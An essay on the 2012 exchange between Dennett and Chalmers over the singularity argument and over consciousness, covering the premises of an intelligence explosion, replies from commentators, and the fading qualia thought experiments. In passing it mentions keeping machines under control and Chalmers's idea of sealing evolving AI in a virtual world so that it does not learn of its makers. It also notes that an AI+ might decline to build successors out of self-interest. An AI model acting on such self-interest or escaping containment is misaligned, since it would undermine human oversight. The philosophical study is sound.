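# Daniel Dennett's "The Mystery of David Chalmers" and the dispute over the singularity

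## Chalmers's 2010 argument for an intelligence explosion

In a 2010 article, the philosopher of mind David Chalmers argued that machines far more intelligent than any human will exist within centuries unless something intervenes. Daniel Dennett, also a philosopher of mind, responded in "The Mystery of David Chalmers" (2012), a commentary in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. He praised the article's clarity, then read it as "a mystery story of sorts", with Chalmers's own view of consciousness as the puzzle. Dennett held that once science has explained what a mind does, nothing about consciousness remains to explain. Chalmers, who wrote *The Conscious Mind* (1996), thinks the hardest part of explaining consciousness would remain.

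### From Good to Chalmers

The core of the argument comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In a 1965 paper, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He had already sketched the idea in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), where he wrote that the outcome might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. In a famous line from the 1965 paper, he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention humans need ever make. Most people who quote the line, including Chalmers, stop there,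 but Gizmodo pointed out that Good's sentence adds a condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Chalmers had thought about the idea since he was a graduate student in Douglas Hofstadter's AI laboratory in the early 1990s, as he recalled in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012). He developed it after being invited to speak at the Singularity Summit, a conference on accelerating technology held in New York in October 2009. Wood wrote up the talk the next day in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation* (2009). Chalmers compared four routes to machine intelligence (programming it directly, copying a brain, machine learning and simulated evolution) and said he thought simulated evolution was the most likely to work. According to Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009), he wanted to breed programs inside a sealed virtual world, select the smartest,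 and keep them from learning about their makers too early.

Chalmers's (2010) main aim in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* was to put Good's reasoning into premises and a conclusion, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He also conceded that a perfectly sealed world is impossible or pointless, since anyone who observes it lets information out.

Chalmers also had to define "singularity", a word that the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced in 1983. Some writers use it for any technological change so fast that nobody can predict its consequences. Others use it for a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. Suppose human-level machines design the next computer chips, and each doubling of speed takes two years of the designers' own working time. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one because the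 designers now think twice as fast, and the next takes six months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is four years, so speed would become infinite after four years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, because in his usage a machine that only thinks faster has not become more intelligent. He uses "singularity" to mean Good's process, whether or not speed also increases and whether or not anything becomes infinite.

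### The premises and the escape clause

Three labels carry the argument. AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. In Chalmers's fuller version the argument runs:

1. Before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI.
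2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. "Before too long" is the sum of one "before long" and two "soon afters", so it also means within centuries. He kept these timescales loose deliberately. Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that human-level AI would arrive by 2030. Chalmers thought the bottleneck was software, so he put little trust in forecasts that extend trends in hardware. In 2010 he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but he gave it a better than even chance of arriving before 2100.

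A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational: people might decide against building AI+, governments might forbid it, or an AI+ might see that a more intelligent successor is not in its own interest. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely to stop the process. But when he asked cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, whether the government would try to prevent AI+, the consensus was that it would not, because holding back would make it more likely that a foreign power would build it first.

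An escape clause this wide can look like cheating. Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who heard Chalmers repeat the talk at the City University of New York in 2009, objected that the argument amounts to asserting something unless something else shows it to be false. The article has an answer. A defeater blocks the use of a capacity, and it does not cover every way in which a singularity might fail to happen. If humans turn out to lack the ability to build anything smarter than themselves, no defeater has intervened and the argument is simply wrong. (The border blurs in places, as Chalmers admits. A shortage of resources could count as an obstacle to using a capacity or as a sign that the capacity was never there.)

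Chalmers also stipulates that intelligence, for the purposes of the argument, is entirely a matter of behaviour and dispositions to behave. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block had argued that a machine could duplicate human behaviour and still lack a mind. Chalmers sets that objection aside because a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood or felt anything. This stipulation matters for the later dispute with Dennett.

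### Getting to AI, and a little past it

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, in the sense of a complex system of parts that interact according to laws, that humans will before long be able to emulate it, and that such an emulation would be AI. To emulate the brain here means to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. Several well-known critics of AI deny that the mind works like a computer program. Roger Penrose, for instance, holds that the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm captures. Chalmers replies that the argument doesn't require AI to be a computer program. If the brain is an unusual kind of physical mechanism, engineers could in principle build an artificial one of the same kind. A more serious objection is that something nonphysical steers the brain and nobody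 can reproduce it. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism, the view that consciousness is something over and above the physical, but he sees little evidence for a version that strong.

The other argument starts from evolution. A process with no intelligence or foresight produced human intelligence, so humans, who have both, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. This argument is the weaker of the two because evolution may have needed extraordinary luck. Its success here is weaker evidence than it seems, since there are observers to ask the question only where it succeeded. After two of his commentators pressed this worry, Chalmers decided in 2012 that it was best to give evolution a secondary role and support the premise mainly with brain emulation.

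That choice creates a difficulty at the second premise, where he relies on what he calls an extendible method: a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent ones. Almost every program ever written could be improved, and the same should be true of a learning algorithm or a simulated evolutionary process. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, since doing it better does not produce more intelligent babies. Brain emulation is not obviously extendible either, because beyond a certain point, copying a brain more faithfully does not make the copy more intelligent.

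So the best route to AI is not by itself a route to AI+. Chalmers argues that emulated brains would nonetheless help to find a method that can be extended. Researchers could run them on faster hardware, put them to work in large groups, alter them, or study them to learn how cognition works. This is plausible, but it is a claim about how research would go, and the first premise doesn't support it. A critic who denies the second premise outright would have to hold that human intelligence is at or near some ceiling, or that the human ability to create intelligence stops at exactly the human level. Neither seems likely in advance, which is all that Chalmers claims.

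### Whether the gains keep coming

The third premise is Good's argument itself, which Chalmers states as a mathematical induction. AI₀ creates AI₁, the first AI+, and δ is the difference in intelligence between them. Each later system AIₙ₊₁ is created by AIₙ and exceeds it in intelligence by at least δ. If every system in the series can produce the next, the series eventually exceeds any given level of intelligence, including AI++.

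The argument depends on the clause "can produce the next". Chalmers supports it with his "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. A numerical example shows why this thesis matters. Suppose a system scores 100 on some measure of intelligence. In one case, every generation adds 10 points. In the other, the first generation adds 10 points, the next 5, the next 2.5, and so on, with the gain halving each time.

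| Generation | Every gain is 10 | Each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 115 |
| 3 | 130 | 117.5 |
| 5 | 150 | 119.375 |
| 10 | 200 | 119.98 |

After *n* generations the steady series stands at 100 + 10*n*, which has no upper limit. Gains larger than 10 would make it grow faster. The other series stands at 100 + 20(1 − 1/2ⁿ), which approaches 120 but never passes it. Chalmers's own example of diminishing returns uses percentages, with a 10% gain followed by 5% and then 2.5%. Compounding these gains raises the limit slightly, to about 121.

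In both columns, every machine designs a machine more intelligent than itself. Good's reasoning, taken informally, establishes only this, which is compatible with intelligence levelling off a fifth above its starting point. The AI researcher Drew McDermott later objected that a series of shrinking increases reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions already require each increase to be at least δ. They do, so the induction is valid, but the claim that each generation can improve on itself by that much is still open to doubt, because a definition doesn't establish what machines can do.

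Chalmers himself raises a further difficulty, which is that the pattern depends partly on how intelligence is measured. If the machines in the steady column are graded on a second test that ranks them in the same order but makes each gain half the previous one, they score 100, 110, 115, 117.5, and there is no explosion, although the machines are the same. Chalmers therefore admits only measures that fit the intuitive idea of intelligence well enough for "far greater than human" to mean what it seems to mean. One can also treat δ as a ratio and define superintelligence as a fixed multiple of the human level. If that multiple is 100, compounding gains of 10% reach it in 49 generations. This version has the advantage of requiring proportionality only for the generations needed to reach that level, and only for some class of systems that humans can build.

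Chalmers thinks that a 10% gain in intelligence would, if anything, lead to gains of more than 10% in the next generation. His evidence is that small differences in design ability among humans produce large differences in what they design. Alan Turing helped to give the world the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. The comparison is suggestive but weak, because Chalmers's thesis is about designing minds rather than computers, and because the comparison covers a single step when the question is what happens at the tenth or the fortieth. As a fallback, Chalmers argues that a limited rise in intelligence together with a very large rise in speed would have some of the same effects, though by his own definitions speed alone is not intelligence.

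A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences at Berkeley offered a parody of the argument that shows the problem. A superteacher is someone trained to teach better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" should follow, which nobody expects. Chalmers says that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the limits of the brain would bring diminishing returns anyway. He thinks a defender can argue that AI design is different, but the difference has to come from facts about design, because the two arguments have the same form. He called the proportionality thesis the key issue and regretted that none of his commentators had concentrated on it.

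### Doing without a measure of intelligence

Many researchers doubt that intelligence is a single thing, or that a scale devised for humans extends to machines. Chalmers therefore offers a second version of the argument that replaces intelligence with two capacities. G is a capacity that amplifies itself, and H is another capacity that people care about and that rises with G. For example, G might be programming ability and H some specific kind of reasoning. If humans can build systems that program better than humans do, and better programmers can build proportionally better programmers, then G explodes. If reasoning improves along with programming, reasoning explodes too.

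Chalmers defines self-amplification using G′(*x*), the highest level of G that a system *x* could give to a system it creates. G is self-amplifying, starting from us, if two conditions hold. First, humans must be able to create something with more G than they have. Second, among the systems that descend from us with ever-increasing G, whenever one has more G than another, its G′ must be greater by at least the same ratio. So if humans stand at 100 and can build a system at 110, that system can build one at 121 or higher, the next can build one at 133.1 or higher, and the series has no ceiling. The link between G and H can be much looser, requiring only that for any level of H, however high, some level of G is enough to reach it.

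This version no longer needs a general measure of intelligence, but it still depends on the proportionality thesis, which is now part of the definition of G. The halving series does not meet that definition, because a system 10% better than its maker (110 against 100) can build something only about 4.5% better than what its maker could build (115 against 110). Whether any real capacity meets it is still an open question. The new version also reveals a gap between G and the things that make people care about a singularity, such as science, weapons, peace or happiness. Each of these would explode only if it were tied to G. Chalmers finds the tie more plausible for science than for happiness. He adds that it would be enough for G to correlate with the ability to create systems that have H, so skilled designers who were not happy themselves might still build happy systems.

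Pigliucci dismissed the argument in 2009. By his account, Chalmers declined to define AI, AI+ or AI++ in the talk, and when questioners pressed him on what intelligence is, he fell back on an unspecified quantity G, related by an unspecified mathematical function to an unspecified set of cognitive capacities. The article answers much of this criticism by defining the three levels and stating precisely how G must relate to G′ and to H. Pigliucci's complaint still holds on one point, because the article does not establish that any particular capacity is G. Programming ability is a candidate, but Chalmers says only that it is "not unreasonable" to expect it to behave as required.

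Pigliucci's further charge that Chalmers was extrapolating from the growth of computing power misses the argument altogether. Richard Brown, who had been at the same talk, replied in *The Singularity, Again* that the case rests on what evolution achieved and on methods that people can extend. Chalmers's article supports Brown, since it rejects hardware trends as a guide. Brown also reports that Ned Block raised a more damaging possibility at a later seminar on the paper, that human intelligence is a disparate "bag of tricks" that will not explode. If Block is right, there may be no G to find.

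In the last part of the article, Chalmers considers the people who would have to live among these machines. He asks whether an upload, a person whose brain processes have moved to a computer, would be conscious, and whether it would be the same person as the original or only a copy.

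## Dennett's 2012 objections to the singularity, and Chalmers's reply

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* devoted two special issues to Chalmers's article in 2012. The guest editor, Uziel Awret, recalled in his *Introduction* (2012) that he and Chalmers settled on the project at the closing party of the 2010 Tucson conference on consciousness, where Chalmers had lectured on the singularity. Awret invited responses from philosophers, AI researchers, science fiction writers, biologists and others. The first issue contained thirteen commentaries, including Dennett's, and the second contained thirteen more and Chalmers's reply. Imprint Academic reprinted the exchange in 2016 as a book, *The Singularity*, with Awret as editor and Chalmers as "keynote author".

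The 26 commentaries had 28 authors, nine of them academic philosophers and eight AI researchers. The rest included an economist, a neuroscientist, a physicist, a psychiatrist and two writers. Until then, people had discussed the singularity mostly on internet forums and in popular books, and Chalmers wanted academics to work on it.

In his reply, Chalmers sorted the commentaries by attitude. About four endorsed the claim that a singularity is likely, and about eleven more leaned that way or at least discussed the possibility sympathetically. He considered Dennett, the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Jesse Prinz mildly sceptical because they played down the idea without quite denying that it would happen. About seven others were sceptical outright. These groups add up to 25 commentaries and leave out only Richard Brown's, which was about consciousness and simulated worlds.

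Supporters and sympathisers therefore outnumbered sceptics by fifteen to ten. This count doesn't show what experts in general thought, because Awret invited many of the contributors and people who think a topic is a waste of time seldom write about it. Dennett wrote mostly about consciousness. Chalmers listed him among three commentators who did so, and Awret wrote that Dennett "sets aside issues about the singularity".

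### An imprudent pastime

Dennett began by calling the article "a remarkable text". He commended its fairness and scholarship, said that Agatha Christie had never plotted anything more tightly, and concluded, "Bravo, Dave". Man Without Qualities' *Chalmers' Singularity* (2012), a blog notice of the new issue, reprinted the passage as a sample and admired its boldness. Some of the praise is plainly sincere, but the detective-story comparison is satirical. Chalmers had written a sober analysis with numbered premises, and Dennett congratulated him on a "cunningly devised intellectual trap". The comparison also makes the singularity the story's setting and Chalmers's view of consciousness the crime.

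In his plainest statement about the singularity itself, Dennett wrote that the first thirty-odd pages of Chalmers's article "did not change my mind about the topic". The computer engineer Wei Dai quoted the passage in March 2012 on the discussion forum LessWrong, in a comment on lukeprog (2012), *Journal of Consciousness Studies issue on the Singularity*. Chalmers's article starts on page 7 of the journal, and Dennett quotes its discussion of consciousness from page 43, so those thirty-odd pages include the whole argument for an intelligence explosion and Chalmers's ideas for making one safe.

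Dennett called thinking about the Singularity "a singularly imprudent pastime, in spite of its air of cautious foresight". He wrote that it "deflects our attention" from a much more serious threat that has already arrived, which is that people are becoming, or have become, slaves of the internet.

Dennett uses the pun on "singularly" and the word "pastime" to make fun of people who believe they are looking out for humanity's future. In the more lurid stories about AI, machines enslave people, and Dennett applies this idea to a technology his readers used every day. He is also making a serious complaint, which Chalmers took to be about dependence on the internet. In *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* (2015), Dennett again treated alarm about the singularity as a distraction.

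Dennett also remarked that the internet threat "shows no sign of being an idle fantasy", which implies that the singularity does show signs of being one. Pigliucci had been blunter in 2009, writing on his blog, Rationally Speaking, that Chalmers's problem was too much science fiction. Neither remark is an argument that machines will stay below any particular level of intelligence.

### Competition for attention

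The AI researcher Drew McDermott also thought that people had more important things to talk about, namely environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war. Chalmers replied to both men that a topic isn't unimportant just because another is more important, and that there are plenty of people to think about both topics. He argued that if there is even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it now. That would leave thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment.

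The logical point is correct, but Dennett claimed both that the internet matters more than the singularity and that the singularity deflects attention from it. The second claim is causal, and it is true only if the people who think about the singularity would otherwise have thought about the internet, or thought about it harder.

The singularity seems unlikely to distract a hundred specialists from the problem of internet dependence. A researcher who gives up on how to give machines good values will probably move to another problem in AI or philosophy, and few would take up internet dependence. The charge of distraction is more plausible for newspapers, governments and the general public, who move from one alarm to the next and may well prefer a spectacular future danger to a dull present one. Whether they do is an empirical question, which Chalmers's answer about the number of people available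 doesn't settle. Dennett's own commentary is a small piece of evidence against him, since he named the internet as the urgent subject but gave most of his ten pages to Chalmers's view of consciousness.

The figure of a hundred people isn't based on any calculation. It is persuasive because it is so small compared with what Chalmers thought was at stake, from a cure for all known diseases to the end of the human race. To reject it, Dennett would have to hold that the chance is far below 1%, or that thinking about the problem now would achieve nothing. The "idle fantasy" remark suggests he thinks the chance is that low, though he gives no estimate. Chalmers answered the second claim by arguing that nobody can judge whether the thinking will help without first doing a good deal of it. This is a strong case for funding the first hundred people, but it would be a weaker one for funding the ten-thousandth,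 because by then there should be results to judge by.

XiXiDu, a commenter in the discussion under lukeprog's post, distrusted this way of reasoning. He argued that multiplying a small probability by a large enough stake makes thousands of activities come out as rational, and that putting numbers on a guess only gives it "a veneer of respectability". The objection has some force, because Chalmers's 1% is a supposition and he offers no method for distinguishing it from 0.1%. But Dennett's "imprudent" is also a judgement about how to spend effort under uncertainty, and it is harder to check without numbers.

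### A scale made by humans

According to Chalmers, Dennett made only one concrete objection to the singularity argument, which was that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be so centred on human beings that it will distort what it is meant to measure.

People build intelligence tests from tasks that people find moderately hard, such as analogies and mental arithmetic. The tests don't measure abilities such as a dog's skill at following a faint scent across a field. Chalmers defines superintelligence by comparison with the gap between a mouse and a human. This comparison makes sense only if mice, humans and machines all have a place on one scale, and if distances at the bottom of the scale are comparable with distances at the top. Calibrating a scale on people doesn't ensure that it meets either condition.

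Chalmers replied that an anthropocentric measure will at least capture something humans care about, so if the argument is sound, its conclusion will still be enormously significant. He added that the argument may also hold under a less anthropocentric measure that humans did not devise.

The appeal to what humans care about supports the importance of the conclusion, but not its truth. Humans care about wit, for example, and a machine could become much wittier without getting any better at designing its successor. The argument requires a quantity that keeps rising from one generation of machines to the next by steps that don't dwindle away, and the fact that people value a quantity is no evidence that it rises this way. The reply about a less anthropocentric measure is more relevant, but Chalmers says only that the argument "may" work there, which leaves a critic free to doubt that it does.

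Dennett could also have taken his objection further. Whether the gains between generations of machines look steady or shrinking depends partly on the test used to measure them. If every test humans can devise distorts what it measures, nobody can say which result is right, and the step from AI+ to AI++ has no definite meaning. That would be a reason to reject the third premise, or at least to refuse to assess it.

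Chalmers could have answered with the version of his argument that replaces general intelligence with the capacity G. If G is programming ability, much of it can be tested with little reliance on human psychology, for example by checking whether a program sorts a list and timing it. Someone would still have to choose the units, and whether better programmers build proportionally better programmers would still be an open question. But the discussion would then have been about how a particular skill grows, which is easier to investigate than whether intelligence is measurable.

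Chalmers concluded that Dennett "does not give any reason to deny any of the argument's premises". That is a fair assessment of the objection as Chalmers reports it.

### Whether a sceptic has to reject a premise

Chalmers wanted critics to name the premise they rejected, and he thought this had partly worked. Of the seven outright sceptics, three engaged with the arguments in detail and four did not really engage. The three mild sceptics all engaged "at least a little", though Chalmers wrote that Dennett did so "just for a moment".

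But a person can think every premise is more likely true than false and still doubt that superintelligence is coming. Suppose someone gives the first premise a probability of 70%, the second 70% if the first is true, and the third 70% if the first two are true. The probability that all three are true is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. If this person also sees an even chance that a defeater such as a war or a ban prevents superintelligence, the probability of getting it within centuries falls to about 17%. Such a person would probably still accept Chalmers's case for the hundred thinkers, because even spread over several centuries, 17% is well above 1%.

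Awret read Hanson as agreeing with all three premises. Hanson objected that the conclusion is too weak to be interesting, because ordinary growth would produce the same result. IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade (the Flynn effect), and civilisation has become far more capable at almost every mental task. Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored the time limit. At three points a decade, scores would rise 90 points in three centuries, which might reach AI+ but would fall far short of the gap between a human and a mouse. Economic and cultural growth may have produced a gap that wide, but it took about 100,000 years, and Chalmers wrote that Hanson gave no argument for expecting the same again within centuries.

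This was a little unfair, because Hanson did offer an argument based on the history of growth. He estimated that the human population doubled about every 100,000 years when people foraged and about every 1,000 years once they farmed. The industrial economy has doubled about every 15 years. Another jump of similar proportion would give an economy that doubles every few months. Two earlier jumps are weak evidence for a third, and Hanson allowed that trends need not continue. Still, an economy growing that fast would presumably need machines to do much of the thinking. If so, Hanson's ordinary growth and Chalmers's explosion could be the same event.

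Prinz's doubts concerned the defeaters. He drew on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, on which superintelligent beings would create so many simulated people that any given person is probably one of them. Prinz reasoned that if a singularity is likely, it has probably happened already, and humans are living in a simulation that its makers will shut down before anyone inside can build an AI++ and threaten them. Chalmers answered that most simulations would probably run unobserved. Superintelligent scientists would start millions of them, leave them running overnight and collect the statistics at the end, and they could probably keep unobserved simulations from causing them any trouble. Both men are guessing about how superintelligent beings would run simulations.

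Prinz also had a more ordinary worry, that disease, environmental destruction or weapons might wipe out humanity first. "Perhaps so, perhaps not", Chalmers replied, and said he was content with the limited conclusion that there will be a singularity absent defeaters. This reply protects the argument but makes it less interesting, because if Prinz is right about the weapons, the argument can be sound even though there will never be a superintelligent machine.

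### McDermott and the missing discussion

McDermott did what Chalmers had asked of critics and attacked the third premise. Besides his objection about shrinking gains, he argued that no method of building intelligent systems can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that he needed only a small extension, enough to get from AI to AI+. He expected the more intelligent systems to then find new and better methods.

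McDermott agreed with Chalmers that it would be surprising if the least intelligence needed for civilisation were also the most that is possible. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if the two were even close, because the space of possible computations is vast and evolution has explored only some of it. If humans do turn out to be near the limit, he added, speed and numbers might make up the difference. He imagined a being that could achieve in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years, and he thought it would be at least as far ahead of humans as humans are of dogs. Such a being would have to work about 158 million times as fast as the whole project. The example also leaves out the work of building plants and separating uranium, which was a large part of the project and which faster thought could speed up only so much.

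Chalmers suspected that the prospects for a full-blown singularity depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he called the commentators' neglect of it "a mild disappointment". Judging by Awret's summary, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander came close to the subject by suggesting that rising intelligence might bring diminishing returns in design capacity. In his reply to Aleksander, Chalmers discussed only how far off AI is and whether its designers would need complete knowledge of their own minds.

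Dennett would have been a good person to take up the question, because his book *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) is largely about how design accumulates and what an unintelligent process can and cannot reach by small improvements. Chalmers wrote that it would be nice to see Dennett treat the singularity as seriously as he treated consciousness in his better work.

### Early readers

The post by lukeprog on 2 March 2012 listed the contents of the first issue and drew 86 comments. The highest-scoring comment ridiculed a paper by the physicist Frank Tipler, who had argued that the laws of physics make a singularity inevitable. XiXiDu complained that many of the contributors already believed in the singularity. Chalmers's later count partly supports this complaint, though it also includes seven people who rejected the idea outright.

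Dennett's remark about the internet prompted a good joke from another commenter, Viliam_Bur, who proposed the "Procrastinarity", the point at which people have built such distracting tools that nobody can concentrate long enough to build better ones. If a disaster set humanity back, the survivors would only reach the next Procrastinarity. This is a better objection to Chalmers than Dennett's, because it describes a way the internet could stop an intelligence explosion, whereas Dennett had said only that the internet deserved the attention more. However, the objection works only if machines would be distracted as well as people, and nobody in the discussion explained why an AI+ would be.

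The 2016 book brought the symposium to a wider audience. Stephen Cave reviewed it for the *Literary Review* in *AI vs IQ*. He wrote that he had once been a sceptic, largely because of the quasi-religious awe around the subject, but now saw good reason to take it seriously. He discussed several contributors but not Dennett. The review includes a worry similar to Dennett's, but Cave credits it to the journalist Bryan Appleyard, who wrote the book's preface and suggested that people are already letting their machines overtake them.

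In the second-highest-scoring comment on lukeprog's post, Wei Dai wrote that Dennett "quickly dismissed the Singularity without really saying why". This is slightly harsh, because it ignores the objection about measurement, but it is accurate about the passage Wei Dai quoted. There Dennett gives a reason for not thinking about the singularity but no reason for believing that it won't happen. Wei Dai added that in the rest of the paper Dennett tries to work out why Chalmers does not share his view of consciousness.

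## Dennett's puzzle about Chalmers and consciousness, and the reply

Chalmers thinks that a computer running a faithful copy of someone's brain would be conscious. He also thinks that consciousness is a further fact beyond the physical facts, so a person who knew every physical fact about a system could still wonder whether it felt anything. Dennett agreed with the first view, rejected the second, and could not see why anyone would hold both, which is the mystery his title refers to.

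Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience "qualia". In *Quining Qualia*, Dennett (1988) described them as "the ways things seem to us" and gave the example of how a glass of milk looks at sunset. A philosophical zombie is an exact physical copy of a person that has no qualia. It clutches its jaw and complains of toothache without feeling any pain. If the idea of a zombie contains no contradiction, the physical facts about a person do not alone guarantee that the person is conscious.

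In a passage that lukeprog posted on LessWrong, Dennett quoted Chalmers's remark that consciousness "seems to be a further fact" and said it was right "so long as we put the emphasis on 'seems'". He called this impression the "Zombic Hunch". The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in *Harnad on Dennett on Chalmers on Consciousness*, quotes him as saying of Chalmers's intuition, "I can feel it myself". So the two men share the hunch but disagree about whether it is evidence of anything.

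### Replacing a brain one per cent at a time

Chalmers's case for conscious computers relies on two thought experiments, published in the 1990s, in which surgeons gradually convert a brain to silicon. Awret notes that Chalmers used gradual uploading again in the 2010 article to support functionalism, the view that a system organised like a conscious brain is conscious whatever it is made of.

A surgeon replaces 1% of a patient's neurons with chips. Each chip responds to signals exactly as its neuron would have, with the same timing, so the other 99% of the brain carries on as before. The surgeon then replaces another 1%, and so on until the whole brain is silicon. At every stage the patient talks and acts exactly as she would have without the surgery.

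Suppose she has a severe toothache throughout. If silicon cannot support consciousness, the pain must disappear by the hundredth operation, either suddenly or gradually. If it disappears suddenly, one operation takes her from severe pain to none. The surgeon could divide that operation into smaller ones, down to a single neuron, and it is hard to believe that all of a person's consciousness depends on one neuron among tens of billions. If the pain fades, she feels perhaps half of it around the fiftieth operation. But the parts of her brain that control speech receive the same signals as before, so she insists that the pain is unbearable. She is attentive and rational but badly wrong about how much pain she feels. Chalmers calls this "fading qualia" and finds it very implausible. He concludes that the toothache stays as it was and that the silicon brain at the end is conscious.

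People do make large mistakes about their own experience. Patients with Anton's syndrome, for example, are blind and insist that they can see. But they have brain damage that impairs their judgement, whereas the half-silicon patient processes information normally.

The fading argument does not rule out that a silicon brain has different experiences from the original, such as seeing blue where the original saw red. The "dancing qualia" argument is meant to rule this out. A surgeon converts the brain in ten operations, replacing 10% of it each time. If the patient sees red at the start and blue at the end, at least one operation must produce a tenth or more of the change, which is enough to notice. For that operation, the surgeon leaves the old neurons in place beside the new chips and installs a switch between them. Each time she flips the switch, the colour the patient sees changes. But the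 rest of the brain receives the same signals either way, so the patient notices nothing, even while staring at the colour. Chalmers finds this as hard to believe as the faded toothache, and infers that systems with the same organisation have the same experiences.

No experiment could check either conclusion, because the chips keep the patient's reports the same whatever happens to her experience. The arguments therefore depend on the judgement that a rational person could not be so wrong about what she feels. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, considers that argument the strongest one for the view that consciousness does not depend on a system's material, but still raises doubts about it. Dennett thought that the arguments worked and that Chalmers had failed to see what they implied.

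### From fading qualia to type-A materialism

According to Chalmers, Dennett liked both arguments and wondered why they had not made Chalmers a type-A materialist. Chalmers coined the term and explained it in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* (1997). A type-A materialist holds that once science has explained how the brain performs its functions, it has explained everything about the mind. A type-B materialist accepts that consciousness poses a separate problem but thinks materialism can accommodate it.

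Dennett's inference is attractive. The half-silicon patient seems absurd because pain does not appear to be separable from what it does, such as making people wince, complain and believe that they are in pain. A zombie would do all of this while feeling no pain. Someone who finds a half-faded toothache incredible but an entirely absent one conceivable therefore seems to reject a partial separation between pain and its usual effects while accepting a complete one.

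Chalmers can reply in two ways. First, the patient is conscious but wrong about her own experience, while a zombie has no experience to be wrong about. Second, and more importantly, Chalmers doesn't believe that zombies exist or that anyone could build one. He says only that they are logically possible, meaning that a description of one contains no contradiction.

Dennett's response was that mere logical possibilities deserve no serious attention. As a rule for making predictions this is sensible. It is logically possible that the next glass of water will turn into wine, and nobody plans for it. But Chalmers wasn't making a prediction. His argument against materialism in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) includes these premises:

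1. People have conscious experiences.
2. The physical facts do not guarantee, as a matter of logic, that people have them.
3. If the physical facts fail to guarantee anything that exists, materialism is false.

One coherent description of a zombie would establish the second premise, however remote zombies are from real life, just as one coherent counterexample shows that a form of argument is invalid. A type-A materialist has to reject this premise, while a type-B materialist can accept it and reject the third. So Dennett cannot dismiss zombies as far-fetched. He has to argue, as he did in the 1990s, that people who think they are imagining a zombie are not really doing so.

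### Vitalism, television and cuteness

In *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness* (1996), Dennett imagined a vitalist, someone who believes that life is something over and above the processes in living things. The vitalist tells a group of molecular biologists that reproduction, growth, metabolism and self-repair are the easy problems, and that the hard problem is life itself. He says he can imagine a thing that does all of this and is not alive. Dennett replies that the vitalist's "exercise in imagination has misfired", and that a biologist who has explained these processes has explained life. Dennett thought Chalmers made the same mistake when he distinguished the "easy" problems of explaining what the mind does from the "hard" problem of explaining experience.

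Dennett drew a second comparison from the history of brain science. The biologist Francis Crick had admitted at the end of a 1994 book that he had said almost nothing about qualia. Dennett invented a neuroscientist called Crock who makes the same admission about perception. Brain scientists once tended to think of vision as a kind of television, in which the eyes send a picture to a screen somewhere in the middle of the brain, and only then does the brain begin to analyse it. In fact the analysis starts in the retina. Crock's separate problem of perception arises only from postponing the analysis, and it disappears once scientists have explained each stage of vision.

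Chalmers had anticipated the comparison with vitalism in 1995. Vitalists, he said, doubted that physical mechanisms could perform the functions of living things. He did not doubt that such mechanisms could perform the functions of the mind, but wanted to know why experience accompanies those functions. Dennett replied that Chalmers was "flatly mistaken", because those functions are what make people wonder about consciousness. He listed what impressed him about his own mind, including his sinking feelings of foreboding, his tears at the memory of a death and his inability to hold more than a few things in mind at once. Every item was a function or a disposition to perform one. Without them, he wrote, nothing remains except "a weird conviction (in some people)" that some indescribable quality is left over.

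Dennett finished with "cutism", the proposal that physicists should add cuteness to mass and charge as a basic property of the world, since some things are just plain cute. Chalmers had proposed treating experience as a basic property, and Dennett thought Chalmers had no better evidence for his proposal than there was for cutism. Even the vitalists had reproduction and metabolism to explain, and anyone could describe these without believing in a life force.

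The vitalist's example shows that a strong sense that something has been left out can be wrong. But vitalists and biologists agreed on what they had to explain, while Dennett and Chalmers do not. Chalmers thinks a theory must account for the hurt of a toothache itself. The facts Dennett wants explained are that people wince, complain and become convinced that there is a hurt left over when everything else has been explained. This is why each man could accuse the other of arguing in a circle. Dennett quoted John Roberts's charge that Chalmers's only evidence for experience as a basic feature of the world was his belief in it, and Chalmers wrote in 2012 that Dennett's arguments work only if they presuppose their conclusion.

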